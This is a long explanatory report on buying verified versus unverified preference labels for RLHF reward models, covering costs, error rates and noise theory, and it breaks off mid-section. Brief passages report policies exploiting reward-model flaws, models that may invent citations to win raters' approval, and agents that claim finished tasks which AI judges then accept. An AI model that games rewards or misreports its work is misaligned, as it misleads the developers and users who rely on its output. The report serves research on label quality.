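# Few verified preference labels or many unverified ones for training reward models

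## What separates a verified preference label from an unverified one?

A reward model scores an answer, and the score is meant to predict how good people would find that answer. Chatbot developers train the reward model on human comparisons, then use its scores to train the chatbot, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each comparison is recorded as a preference label, which says which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. The rater can simply read both answers and pick one, or can first check whether their claims are true, which makes the label verified. Checking takes longer, so the same money buys fewer labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) counts this trade-off between cost and quality among the fundamental problems of RLHF, meaning those that no refinement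 of the method would fully remove.

### From a choice to a training signal

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to write fluent text from large collections of documents, and usually also from example answers that people wrote. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers then train on human preferences because good example answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness often have no single correct answer to imitate. Most people can compare two candidate answers without much trouble.

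A language model writes two answers to one prompt, and a rater chooses between them. When several raters judge the same pair, developers combine their votes, often by majority. Developers then train the reward model on these choices. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer (the part that predicts the next word) is replaced with one that outputs a single score.

The last step is policy optimisation. An algorithm adjusts the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because without it the policy can end up exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of answering better. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy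 on the preference labels themselves, so bad labels harm the policy there too.

The link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

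The function σ, the logistic function, turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive gap into near certainty. Adding ten points to every score changes no probability, so a score means something only relative to other scores. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss, averaged over all labels:

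loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 73%. If the next label is A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the label is B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores the other way about 2.7 times as hard (0.73 against 0.27), because the label contradicts what the model has learned so far. The push is just as strong when that label is a mistake, because the loss doesn't account for how carefully the rater looked.

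### Two answers about a telescope

Suppose a user asks which telescope took the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, and the language model writes two answers.

The Webb answer is, without hedging, that the James Webb Space Telescope took the image and that the planet was the gas giant HIP 65426 b. It cites a September 2022 NASA post headlined "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World". The shorter Chile answer is that it was probably the Very Large Telescope in Chile, which imaged an object called 2M1207 b in 2004. It links to a different NASA page.

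Although the pair is invented, Google's chatbot Bard gave the Webb answer almost word for word in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's shares fell by nearly 8% after the press noticed the mistake.

To a rater who reads the two answers without checking them, the Webb answer sounds confident and includes a planet's name, a date and a headline from the space agency, while the other answer hedges. Unless the rater knows some astronomy, the Webb answer looks better.

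A rater who opens the source has to read past its opening to find that it contradicts the claim it is supposed to support. NASA (2022) begins its post announcing the image with "For the first time", and the sentence goes on to describe the first time astronomers used *Webb* to image an exoplanet. Someone who stops reading there could become more confident in the wrong answer. Further down, NASA mentions that astronomers discovered and imaged this same planet in 2017 with an instrument on the Very Large Telescope, and near the end it states that the Hubble telescope had captured direct images of exoplanets before. The post does not establish who was first, so the rater also has to open the Chile answer's link, NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010). That page credits the Very Large Telescope with the first image, in 2004, and dates the confirmation that the object was a planet to 2005. The rater now gives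 the label to the Chile answer.

### Verified and unverified labels

A rater gives a verified preference label after checking the answers' claims against evidence, by opening sources, running code or working through the calculation. An unverified label is based only on reading the answers.

A preference label is verified only if the rater checked the answer, and having the means to check is not enough. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two collections of comparisons between scientific answers with citations. The raters in both were researchers or doctoral-level annotators with access to the cited sources. Hou and colleagues still caution that experts judge citations lazily or by rule of thumb, and that many collection protocols don't specify what raters should look for. One result is consistent with this concern. In the smaller collection,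 of 169 comparisons, raters marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, a fault anyone can spot without opening a source.

Developers have sometimes openly accepted unverified labels. Anthropic told the crowdworkers behind its early assistant that lying is not helpful and asked them to reward honest answers, but it did not expect them to do much fact-checking, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking them.

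*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, used both people and language models to verify preference labels. Its annotators followed strict guidelines and could use search engines and leading language models. They prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs they could not decide. To save annotators' time, language models checked many of the objective pairs in advance, in batches. People verify such labels only in part, so their quality depends on how often the checking model is right.

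Fabricated references are the clearest example of what a rater misses by not checking. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that an invented citation looks as well supported as a real one to anybody who does not look it up. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on only the surface features of citations, with no information on whether the cited works exist. It favoured the output of models that had gone through post-training (the stage that includes RLHF) 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. Those models also invented citations more often. Naboulsi notes that the experiment does not prove that rewards cause the inventing, which would take a study that varies the reward during training.

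### Slips and shared mistakes

The error rate of a set of labels is the share whose preferred answer a full and competent check would reject. A label that favors the Webb answer is an error, whoever gives it. Verified labels can be wrong too, as with the rater who stops at "For the first time". Their error rate should be lower than that of unverified labels, but how much lower depends on the task and has to be measured.

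Errors come in two patterns. A random error is equally likely in either direction and has nothing to do with the content of the answers. For example, a rater sees that the Chile answer is right but clicks the wrong button, or loses concentration at the end of a shift. Casper and colleagues list limited time, attention and care among the causes of mistakes, and note that paying raters per example gives them a reason to cut corners. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) simulates random error in the standard way, by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in each label with a fixed probability p.

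A systematic error is one that many raters make in the same direction because of some feature of the answer, such as its length, a confident tone, or the headline in the Webb answer.

In a hypothetical example, if 100 raters judge the telescope pair and 20 of them make random mistakes, 80 labels will favour the Chile answer and 20 the Webb answer. The Bradley-Terry formula then fits best with a gap of log(80/20), about 1.4, in favour of the Chile answer. The gap is smaller than it would be without mistakes, but it still favours the correct answer. If the headline instead misleads 65 of the 100 raters, the best fit is a gap of about 0.6 in favour of the Webb answer, and adding more raters who are misled at the same rate would only reinforce the error.

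Shared mistakes of this type do occur in real votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing chatbots that search the web. For roughly 800 of the conversations, they used a language model to classify each citation by whether the linked page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They then added terms for these counts to the Bradley-Terry model. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant ones were associated with almost as many (0.27). Contradicting citations, like the one in the Webb answer, had no significant association with votes. These are correlations based on a model's classifications, so a stricter design could change the figures. Still, voters who routinely opened the links would be unlikely to have rewarded irrelevant citations nearly as much as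 supporting ones.

The direction of systematic error depends on the raters and the task, however. *SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers comparing answers about scientific literature on its platform clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations, and favoured long answers less than Search Arena's raters did (a coefficient of 0.14 against 0.33). Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 comparisons from the same platform and found that having more citations slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning. A developer therefore cannot assume that what misled one group of raters will mislead another.

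### Where checking has nothing to offer

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair, and found real disagreement in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples examined by hand, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, level of difficulty or a prompt open to several readings. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Raters split between an answer of 356 words and one of 53, and no source settles which is better. Factual errors and defective output played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

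*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence about facts that hold independently of them from raters who stand in for a population's preferences. A developer may reasonably treat disagreement about facts as noise, but disagreement about preferences is part of what the developer wants to know. Error rate in the sense above applies only to facts, so agreement figures can't be read as error rates. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of their pairs, and the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. Part of the remaining 32% is surely a difference in what people wanted from the answer, which the person who typed the question knew best. High agreement doesn't show that labels are correct either, since raters who are all misled by the same headline will agree perfectly.

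Some labels reflect neither a factual mistake nor a real preference, so checking sources would not fix them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often give a response without holding any opinion, which behavioural scientists have documented for sixty years. When they removed the least consistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

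### What a fixed budget buys

Where there are facts to check, the choice starts from simple arithmetic. The number of labels a developer can buy is the budget divided by the cost per label:

n = B / c

If an unverified label costs $1 and a verified one costs $10 (round numbers for illustration), a $10,000 budget buys 10,000 unverified labels, 1,000 verified ones, or a mixture with the same total cost. The cost ratio, the cost of a verified label divided by that of an unverified one, is 10 here, so each verified label has to improve the reward model as much as ten unverified ones to be worth its price.

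Whether verification is worth its cost depends first on the error rates of both kinds of label. Checking adds little when quick readers are nearly always right, but their labels carry very little information when they do only slightly better than a coin toss. The error rates determine a break-even ratio between the cost of a verified label and that of an unverified one, at which both kinds improve the reward model equally per dollar. If the actual ratio is lower, the developer should buy verified labels.

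This comparison holds only if the errors are random, so a developer needs to know whether they tend to favor the same kind of response, as well as the cost ratio and the error rate. The cost ratio is easy to get from payroll records. The other two require a sample of pairs that somebody has checked in full. Comparing that sample with quick labels on the same pairs gives the error rate, and sorting the errors by response length, tone or number of citations shows whether they follow such a pattern.

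## What does verification cost, and how many errors does it remove?

Developers rarely publish what they pay for preference labels. The most detailed public figures come from researchers who hired people to check AI output for a benchmark, a fixed set of test items used to compare models.

### Prices and hours

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models, and split the answers into single claims. Three professional annotators then judged every claim. They read the question and the full answer, opened up to ten web pages in a fixed order until they could reach a verdict, and recorded the passage that settled it. Each annotator's check of a claim took about three minutes, and all the checks took 294 hours. The contract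 cost roughly $14,600, which is about $50 per hour of work, $2.50 per check, and $7.50 per claim for all three checks.

A rater who had to find the sources would need longer than three minutes. Niwa and colleagues had a language model write the search queries and collected the pages before the annotators began. They also left out PDF files, because long documents would have cost too much to read, and told annotators not to follow links.

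The average answer contained 11.3 claims, which take one annotator about 34 minutes to check. A preference label compares two answers, so one fully verified label would take about 68 minutes and cost $57 at these rates, or $170 if three people check every claim, as they did here.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had annotators decide whether an AI agent operating a computer had completed its task. This meant reading a record of up to 100 steps, with screenshots, actions and the agent's stated reasoning. Three annotators judged each run independently, two senior reviewers settled disagreements, and the hardest cases went through another check. This took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 finished items, or 47 minutes per item. A typical verdict took slightly less time, since some of the hours went into runs that the reviewers threw out. The 47 minutes also cover at least three readings,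 so each reading took at most 16 minutes on average. Much of the time went into repeated readings, because nobody can judge such a run without going through the record.

The cost gap between quick and careful labels is much smaller when both require looking at the same material. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five annotators label videos of a robot folding towels. When the annotators only had to mark whether the robot was progressing, regressing or standing still, each finished 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, just under two minutes apiece. When they had to find the exact moment one step ended and the next began, each finished 100, so the careful labels took 2.5 times as long. Neither task involved checking facts, so this is only a rough lower end for the cost ratio.

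### From minutes to a cost ratio

For written answers, the number of claims matters most. Suppose that a quick comparison takes t minutes, and that a rater who verifies also checks k claims in each answer at m minutes per claim. If both raters earn the same wage, then:

cost ratio = (t + 2km) / t = 1 + 2km / t

The table uses the three minutes per claim that Niwa and colleagues measured. The times for a quick comparison are assumed. Two minutes is close to the pace of the towel-video annotators, and four minutes allows time to read long answers.

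| Claims checked in each answer | Checking time for the pair | Cost ratio, quick label takes 2 minutes | Cost ratio, quick label takes 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 18 minutes | 10 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 66 minutes | 34 | 17.5 |

The middle row is probably the most useful one for a developer. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark which claims answered the question directly, and only a quarter did, just under three per answer. Checking only those claims gives a ratio between 5 and 10. The ratio passes 100 if three people check all eleven claims to produce one label and a single person gives the quick label.

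Some pairs take less time to verify than the formula implies. In the telescope example, one fact decides the comparison, so a rater can stop after establishing which telescope came first. Claims that appear in both answers need only one check. But verification costs more if it requires specialists with higher wages. A developer who pays quick readers $15 an hour and checkers $50 has to multiply every ratio in the table by about 3.3.

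### How many ordinary labels are wrong?

Published estimates run from about 1% to nearly half, largely because the researchers measured different things.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives a noise range of 19 to 37% for crowd workers, where a noisy preference is one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. But that range is the rate at which human judges disagreed with each other, not an error rate. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), where the judges, mostly graduate students, agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when they were counted, which leaves disagreement rates of 19% and 37%.

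Disagreement can still give a rough idea of the error rate. Suppose there is a correct choice, and two raters each miss it with probability e, independently of one another. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

A disagreement rate of 19% then corresponds to an error rate of about 11% per rater. (The formula doesn't apply to the 37% figure, which includes ties.) The true error rate is higher if raters share mistakes and lower if they disagree about taste. In the samples of Zhang and colleagues, factual errors or defective output played a part in 14 to 24% of disagreements. If the same share holds here, only about 3 to 5 comparisons in 100 would involve a visible dispute that checking the facts could help settle. That is a guess at the scale, since the datasets differ, and it leaves out every factual mistake on which the raters agreed.

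The 39% figure for HH-RLHF, the public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic's early assistant, needs even more caution. The dataset's crowdworkers were not required to check facts. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the figure with Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained model's predictions make that label look improbable. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, which Pan and colleagues describe only as potentially noisy. No people rechecked the labels for this estimate.

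The estimate may be so high because Pan and colleagues' method scores answers one at a time. The 321,600 samples are almost exactly twice the roughly 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues count in the Anthropic data, so each sample appears to be a single answer labeled "chosen" or "rejected". When a rater picks the better of two good answers, the other is labeled "rejected" even though it looks fine by itself. A program that sees only that answer could easily take the label for a mistake, although the rater chose correctly.

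The other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.8% of SHP, which infers preferences between Reddit comments from users' votes, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer, in which people rated each answer separately. HelpSteer's annotators probably weren't ten times as careful as Anthropic's. A developer should not assume a 39% error rate for unverified labels when budgeting.

Factual questions leave much more room for error than average disagreement figures suggest. Niwa and colleagues' annotators found that 21% of the claims they could settle were false, or about 1.5 false claims per answer. The questions came from misleading posts, so they were probably harder than what users normally ask.

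### What checking removes and what it leaves

None of these studies measured the benefit directly by having the same people label the same pairs twice, once on reading alone and once after a check. The closest evidence comes from AI judges. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, built 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions and tested how often models picked the better answer, first without help and then with a reference answer. The reference answer cut the error rate of Claude Opus 4.7 from 13% to 8%, that of GPT-5.2 from 19% to 11%, and that of GPT-4o from 25% to 21%. Across the five models tested this way, it removed between 14 and 42% of the errors.

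Those gains may be somewhat overstated. The annotators who wrote the scoring criteria behind the labels worked from the same reference answers, so a model that saw them also learned something about how the researchers had decided which answer was better. A reference answer is also more convenient than a set of sources, because somebody else has already worked out what is true.

Niwa and colleagues measured how well models sorted claims into supported, refuted and undecidable, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 from memory, 0.70 when it had to pick the relevant text out of up to ten pages, and 0.77 when it received the passage that the human annotators had relied on. Finding the right passage is evidently a large part of verifying a claim, and this seems to be true for people too. When two more annotators received 50 of the claims together with the passage, their verdicts matched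 each other and the original label 94% of the time.

Many claims remain unresolved even after a proper check. In Niwa and colleagues' data, annotators could not settle 29% of claims from the available pages, and another 9% made no checkable statement, such as a remark that a budget is large without any figure. Even among claims that directly answer the question, a third ended without a verdict. More time, a paid archive or a phone call would settle some of these claims, but not others, such as a claim about a secret agreement. If the choice of the better answer depends on a claim that can't be settled, the rater has to rely on an impression, and the developer has paid the higher price for what is in effect an unverified label.

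Raters who check answers still make mistakes. Huang and colleagues gave their annotators written criteria and pairs already selected so that one answer scored clearly higher than the other. Yet in a blind second check of 5% of the pairs, agreement was only 79%, or 84% without ties. By the formula above, 16% disagreement means that each rater was wrong in about 9% of cases. The sample had fewer than 70 pairs, so the agreement rate could easily be off by ten points in either direction. Still, developers shouldn't assume that verified labels are free of errors, particularly in fields such as law, where competent people read the same material differently.

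### Raters who hand the check to an AI

The figures so far assume that the rater does the checking. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, reported that several OpenAI contractors had been fired for using AI to do their work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, an International Business Times summary of the report, quotes one contractor as saying that colleagues used AI "all the time". Another person, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

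These accounts come from a handful of anonymous workers and do not establish how common the practice is, but they show why it is hard to stop. Reviewers who audit other contractors are not allowed to use AI-detection software, because OpenAI's guidelines describe it as unreliable. They have to look for patterns such as repetitive phrasing, many em dashes and unusually fast work. A preference label made by clicking on the better answer has no phrasing to examine, so speed is the only one of these signs left, and a contractor can hide it by waiting a few minutes before clicking.

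A label that a rater copies from a chatbot is a pseudo-label, a preference label that comes from a model instead of a person. The developer could have produced it directly for very little money. People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models* reports that the contractors were paid up to $50 an hour. Copied labels can also make the data look better than it is. Raters who consult similar chatbots will agree more often, and a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality will reward them for it.

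Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, explain why better pay for accurate work does not solve this. In their model, an AI assistant suggests an output and is wrong with probability p. The rater chooses how much effort e to make, between 0 and 1, and corrects a wrong suggestion with probability q(e). The chance that the final label is correct is:

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

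Effort makes a difference only in the fraction p of cases in which the assistant is wrong. Suppose for simplicity that q(e) = e, effort costs the rater e²/2, and the developer pays R for every correct label. The rater's average payoff is then R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2, which is highest at e = Rp. To get half of full effort from a rater whose assistant is wrong 20% of the time, the developer has to pay 2.5 per correct label, when full effort costs the rater 0.5. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, the price rises to 50, because a rater who accepts every suggestion is already right 99% of the time.

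Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse, and they prove that it affects every payment rule that depends only on observed accuracy. As the assistant improves, the pay needed to keep raters' effort above any fixed level grows without limit, and at least as fast as 1/p when pay is proportional to accuracy. The proof also covers random spot checks, bonuses for agreeing with other raters, and gold questions, which are items whose correct answer the developer already knows. Gold questions fail because the assistant usually gets them right too, so a rater who copies it passes.

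Their remedy is a hidden test item called a sentinel. With a small probability ρ, the developer makes the assistant give a wrong suggestion on purpose, and pays a bonus b if the rater corrects it. In the same simple case, if the rater values each extra dollar equally, the rater's best level of effort is e = ρb, which no longer depends on the assistant's own error rate. If 5% of items are sentinels and the bonus is 10, the rater again makes half of full effort, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per item, however accurate the assistant is.

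Sentinels work only if raters cannot tell them from normal items. Yin and colleagues suggest making small changes to real AI output, or reusing old AI mistakes that people have since corrected. For preference labels, a sentinel could be a pair in which the assistant's summary of the evidence supports the wrong answer.

The method is harder to apply in OpenAI's situation, because the developer doesn't control the suggestions contractors get when they secretly consult their own chatbots. The developer would have to find pairs that common chatbots get wrong and add them to the tasks. Yin and colleagues mention this option but warn that it can distort the mix of tasks. The model also assumes that raters know the odds and weigh effort against pay, which a tired contractor may not do.

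### Letting an AI gather the evidence

A developer can let AI help search for evidence and leave the verdict to the rater. OpenAI did this in 2021 with WebGPT, a model that collected references while browsing the web so that raters could check its answers against sources without searching themselves. DeepMind's researchers did something similar in 2022 with GopherCite, which attached quotations to its answers, but they cautioned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false.

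AI that points annotators to the right passage could save a lot of time, because searching takes up so much of it. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had about nine candidate pages per claim, and only 7% of those pages were used as evidence for a verdict. If AI help cut a check from three minutes to one, the cost ratio would fall from 10 to 4 for answers with three claims, and from 34 to 12 for answers with eleven. These numbers assume that a quick label takes two minutes, and the one-minute check is a guess.

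The savings come with a new source of shared mistakes, especially if the AI also offers a verdict. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges of computer-use runs and found that they accepted failed runs as successes far more often than the reverse, typically when the agent announced that it had finished the task. On the 284 hardest runs, the best model was right less than 70% of the time and the average model 52%. Raters who trust verdicts from the same model all pick up its leniency.

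An AI checker's verdicts also depend on what it sees alongside the claim. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, a small Japanese model, each claim with the passage that decides it, and the model marked 54% of claims as supported. Adding the original question and the full answer raised that share to 93%, even though the prompt told the model to judge only the claim. The other three open models showed a similar bias, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed little. A developer who builds a checking tool on a small model should therefore show it one claim at a time, without the surrounding answer.

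Raters who see the same search results can make the same mistakes, even if the AI never gives a verdict. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark a claim that something had not happened as supported if none of the collected pages mentioned the event. One such claim was that Japan's weather agency had not announced extreme heat for April 2024. A badly worded search query could have led all three annotators to approve a false claim, and their agreement would have made the label look reliable. Running a second search with different wording on a sample of these claims would show how often that happens.

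## If errors are random, how many unverified labels replace a verified one?

If errors are random, learning theory lets us calculate how many unverified labels replace a verified one using only the error rates of the two kinds of rater.

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published the calculation in 1988 for programs that learn to sort items into two classes from examples, some of which are mislabeled. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a modern version of the proof. Preference labels fit this setting because each comparison has two possible outcomes. Liu and colleagues show that the match is exact when a reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Training the model is then logistic regression, a standard two-class method, on the differences between the two answers' features.

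### From flipped labels to a weaker signal

Suppose a reward model prefers the worse answer in a share R of pairs, and a developer tests it against labels with error rate e. The model and the label disagree if the label is right and the model wrong, which has probability (1 − e)R, or if the label is wrong and the model right, which has probability e(1 − R). When both are wrong they agree, since there are only two answers to pick from. Adding the two cases gives:

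measured disagreement = (1 − e)R + e(1 − R) = e + (1 − 2e)R

The first term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which one looks best. The factor (1 − 2e) shrinks the differences between models. If one model is wrong on 10% of pairs and another on 20%, the gap between them is ten points with error-free labels. With 25% wrong labels, the models disagree with 30% and 35% of the labels, so the gap is five points. With 40% wrong labels, they disagree with 42% and 44%, so the gap is two points. The better model still disagrees with fewer labels at any error rate below one half.

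A narrower gap is harder to see in a limited sample. A disagreement rate measured on n labels varies by chance around its true value, and the size of that variation falls in proportion to 1/√n. If the gap is half as wide, the variation has to be half as large too, which takes four times as many labels. In general:

labels needed ∝ 1 / (1 − 2e)²

Angluin and Laird turned this into a guarantee. Suppose a developer chooses among N candidate models, one of which is always right, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Its true error rate will be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is at least:

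2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

For 1,000 candidates, a target error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives about 2,100 labels when none are wrong, 8,500 when a quarter are wrong, and 53,000 when 40% are. These totals are higher than necessary, since later bounds grow with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) gives one such bound, with the same factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². The factor also remains when the number of candidates is infinite, as it is for a reward model with adjustable weights, but a measure of the model family's complexity replaces ln N.

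### What the rule assumes

The proof requires that every label has the same chance of being wrong, that one error does not make another more likely, and that the error rate is below one half.

Real raters find some pairs harder than others, so the equal-rate assumption is false. This matters little if one candidate model is always right. Each pair's error rate is still below one half, so every mistake a model makes raises its measured disagreement with the labels, and the perfect model has the lowest. Diochnos shows that learning gets no harder even if a hostile labeler gets random chances to mislabel pairs and chooses which to use.

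Unequal error rates are a bigger problem when every candidate makes mistakes, as real reward models do. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of pairs, all involving an answer that ignores the instructions, which quick raters always catch. Model B is wrong on 15% of pairs, all depending on a fact, where quick raters err 40% of the time. A's mistakes raise its disagreement with the labels by ten points. B's mistakes raise it by only three, because B disagrees with 60% of the labels on those pairs and a correct model would disagree with 40%. B therefore agrees with the quick labels more often than A does, although it is wrong more often, and extra quick labels would only confirm that result.

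Whether the errors are random matters even more. Diochnos also covers a harsher case, in which an adversary can replace whole examples, both items and labels. No method can then guarantee an error rate below 10% once about 9% of the examples are corrupt. If labels are instead flipped at random, the same target can be reached even when 40% of them are wrong, given enough labels. The calculation doesn't cover mistakes that many raters share, because those mistakes are not independent.

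Under these assumptions, a developer can also find an upper limit on the error rate e without verifying any labels. Since R cannot be negative, a model's measured disagreement is never lower than e, apart from chance. If a reward model disagrees with 28% of held-out labels, at most about 28% of those labels are wrong. The limit fails if raters share mistakes, because the reward model can learn those mistakes and agree with them.

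### The break-even cost ratio

By the same rule, n labels with error rate e are worth about n(1 − 2e)² error-free labels. In the earlier example, $10,000 bought either 10,000 unverified labels or 1,000 verified ones. If 25% of the unverified labels and 5% of the verified ones are wrong, the unverified set is worth about 2,500 error-free labels and the verified set about 810. If 40% of the unverified labels are wrong, the unverified set is worth only about 400, and the verified labels are the better buy.

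Write v for the error rate of verified labels, u for that of unverified ones, and c for each kind's cost. Both purchases are equally good when each dollar buys the same number of error-free equivalents:

(1 − 2v)² / c(verified) = (1 − 2u)² / c(unverified)

Rearranging gives the break-even cost ratio:

c(verified) / c(unverified) = ((1 − 2v) / (1 − 2u))²

| Unverified error rate | Unverified labels worth one error-free label | Break-even cost ratio if 5% of verified labels are wrong | Break-even cost ratio if 10% of verified labels are wrong |
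|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 35% | 11 | 9 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| 45% | 100 | 81 | 64 |

Verification is the better use of a labeling budget if a verified label costs fewer times as much as an unverified one than the figure in the table. The earlier estimate for checking about three claims per answer was 5 to 10 times as much. At those ratios, quick raters would have to be wrong roughly 30 to 36% of the time for verification to break even, assuming that 5% of verified labels are wrong.

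The break-even ratio rises so steeply near 50% because wrong labels cancel right ones. Among 100 labels with a 20% error rate, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, which leaves a surplus of 60 right labels. At 40% the surplus is 20, and at 45% it is 10. Chance typically shifts the surplus by about 8 to 10 in either direction at these error rates. Going from 20% to 25% therefore removes a sixth of the surplus, while going from 40% to 45% halves it and quadruples the number of labels needed to distinguish it from chance. At 50% the expected surplus is zero. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) trained classifiers on labels that were right with various probabilities, and at 50% adding data did not help.

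When the error rate is high, it therefore takes many checked labels to estimate the break-even ratio. If a developer fully checks 100 quick labels and finds 20 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 12 and 28%, which puts the break-even ratio between 1.4 and 4.2. If 40 are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 50%, and the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to infinity. Checking 1,000 labels and finding the same 40% error rate would only narrow the ratio to between about 12 and 41.

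### What flips do to the scores

The argument so far concerns which answer a reward model ranks higher. Policy optimisation also uses how far apart the scores are, and random errors distort that. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, work out the effect for the Bradley-Terry model. If error-free raters would choose answer A with probability p, then the probability that a label names A is:

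p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Training fits the reward model's scores to p′, so the model learns a score gap of log(p′/(1 − p′)) instead of the true gap of log(p/(1 − p)).

| Chance that an error-free rater prefers A | True score gap | Gap learned with 25% errors | Gap learned with 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.07 | 0.40 |

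Each preference keeps its direction, and a stronger preference still has a larger gap. But all the gaps shrink, and larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. No learned gap can exceed log((1 − e)/e), which is 1.10 at a 25% error rate, however clear the preference. The true gap in the last row is eleven times the gap in the first, but with 25% errors the learned gap is only about five times as large.

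When score gaps are smaller, the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point has a relatively larger effect, so the policy improves less. Lowering the penalty can make up for the overall shrinkage, but not for some gaps shrinking more than others.

The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose error-free raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between A and C is then 2.197 + 2.197 = 4.394. With 25% errors, the labels imply a gap of 0.85 for each neighbouring pair but only 1.07 between A and C, less than the sum of 1.69. No set of three scores fits all three gaps, so the reward model's scores are a compromise that depends partly on which pairs the developer collected.

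Clear preferences also lose more to random errors than the squared rule implies. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data pin down an unknown quantity, shows what one label reveals about the score gap:

information per label = (1 − 2e)² × p²(1 − p)² / (p′(1 − p′))

When p is one half, the information per label is proportional to (1 − 2e)², as before. When error-free raters would split 95 to 5, a verified label with a 5% error rate carries about 7.5 times as much information as an unverified one with a 25% error rate, compared with 3.2 times for an even split. The size of the gap in a lopsided pair is estimated mostly from how rare dissenting votes are, and random errors make those few votes hard to distinguish from mistakes. The figures in the break-even table are therefore minimums for lopsided pairs at the stated error rates. However, quick raters probably make fewer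 mistakes on such pairs, which would reduce the advantage of verified labels.

### Several quick labels on the same pair

Instead of verifying, a developer can ask several people for a quick label on the same pair and keep the majority's choice. With three independent raters, the majority is wrong if two or all three of them are:

error rate of three votes = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

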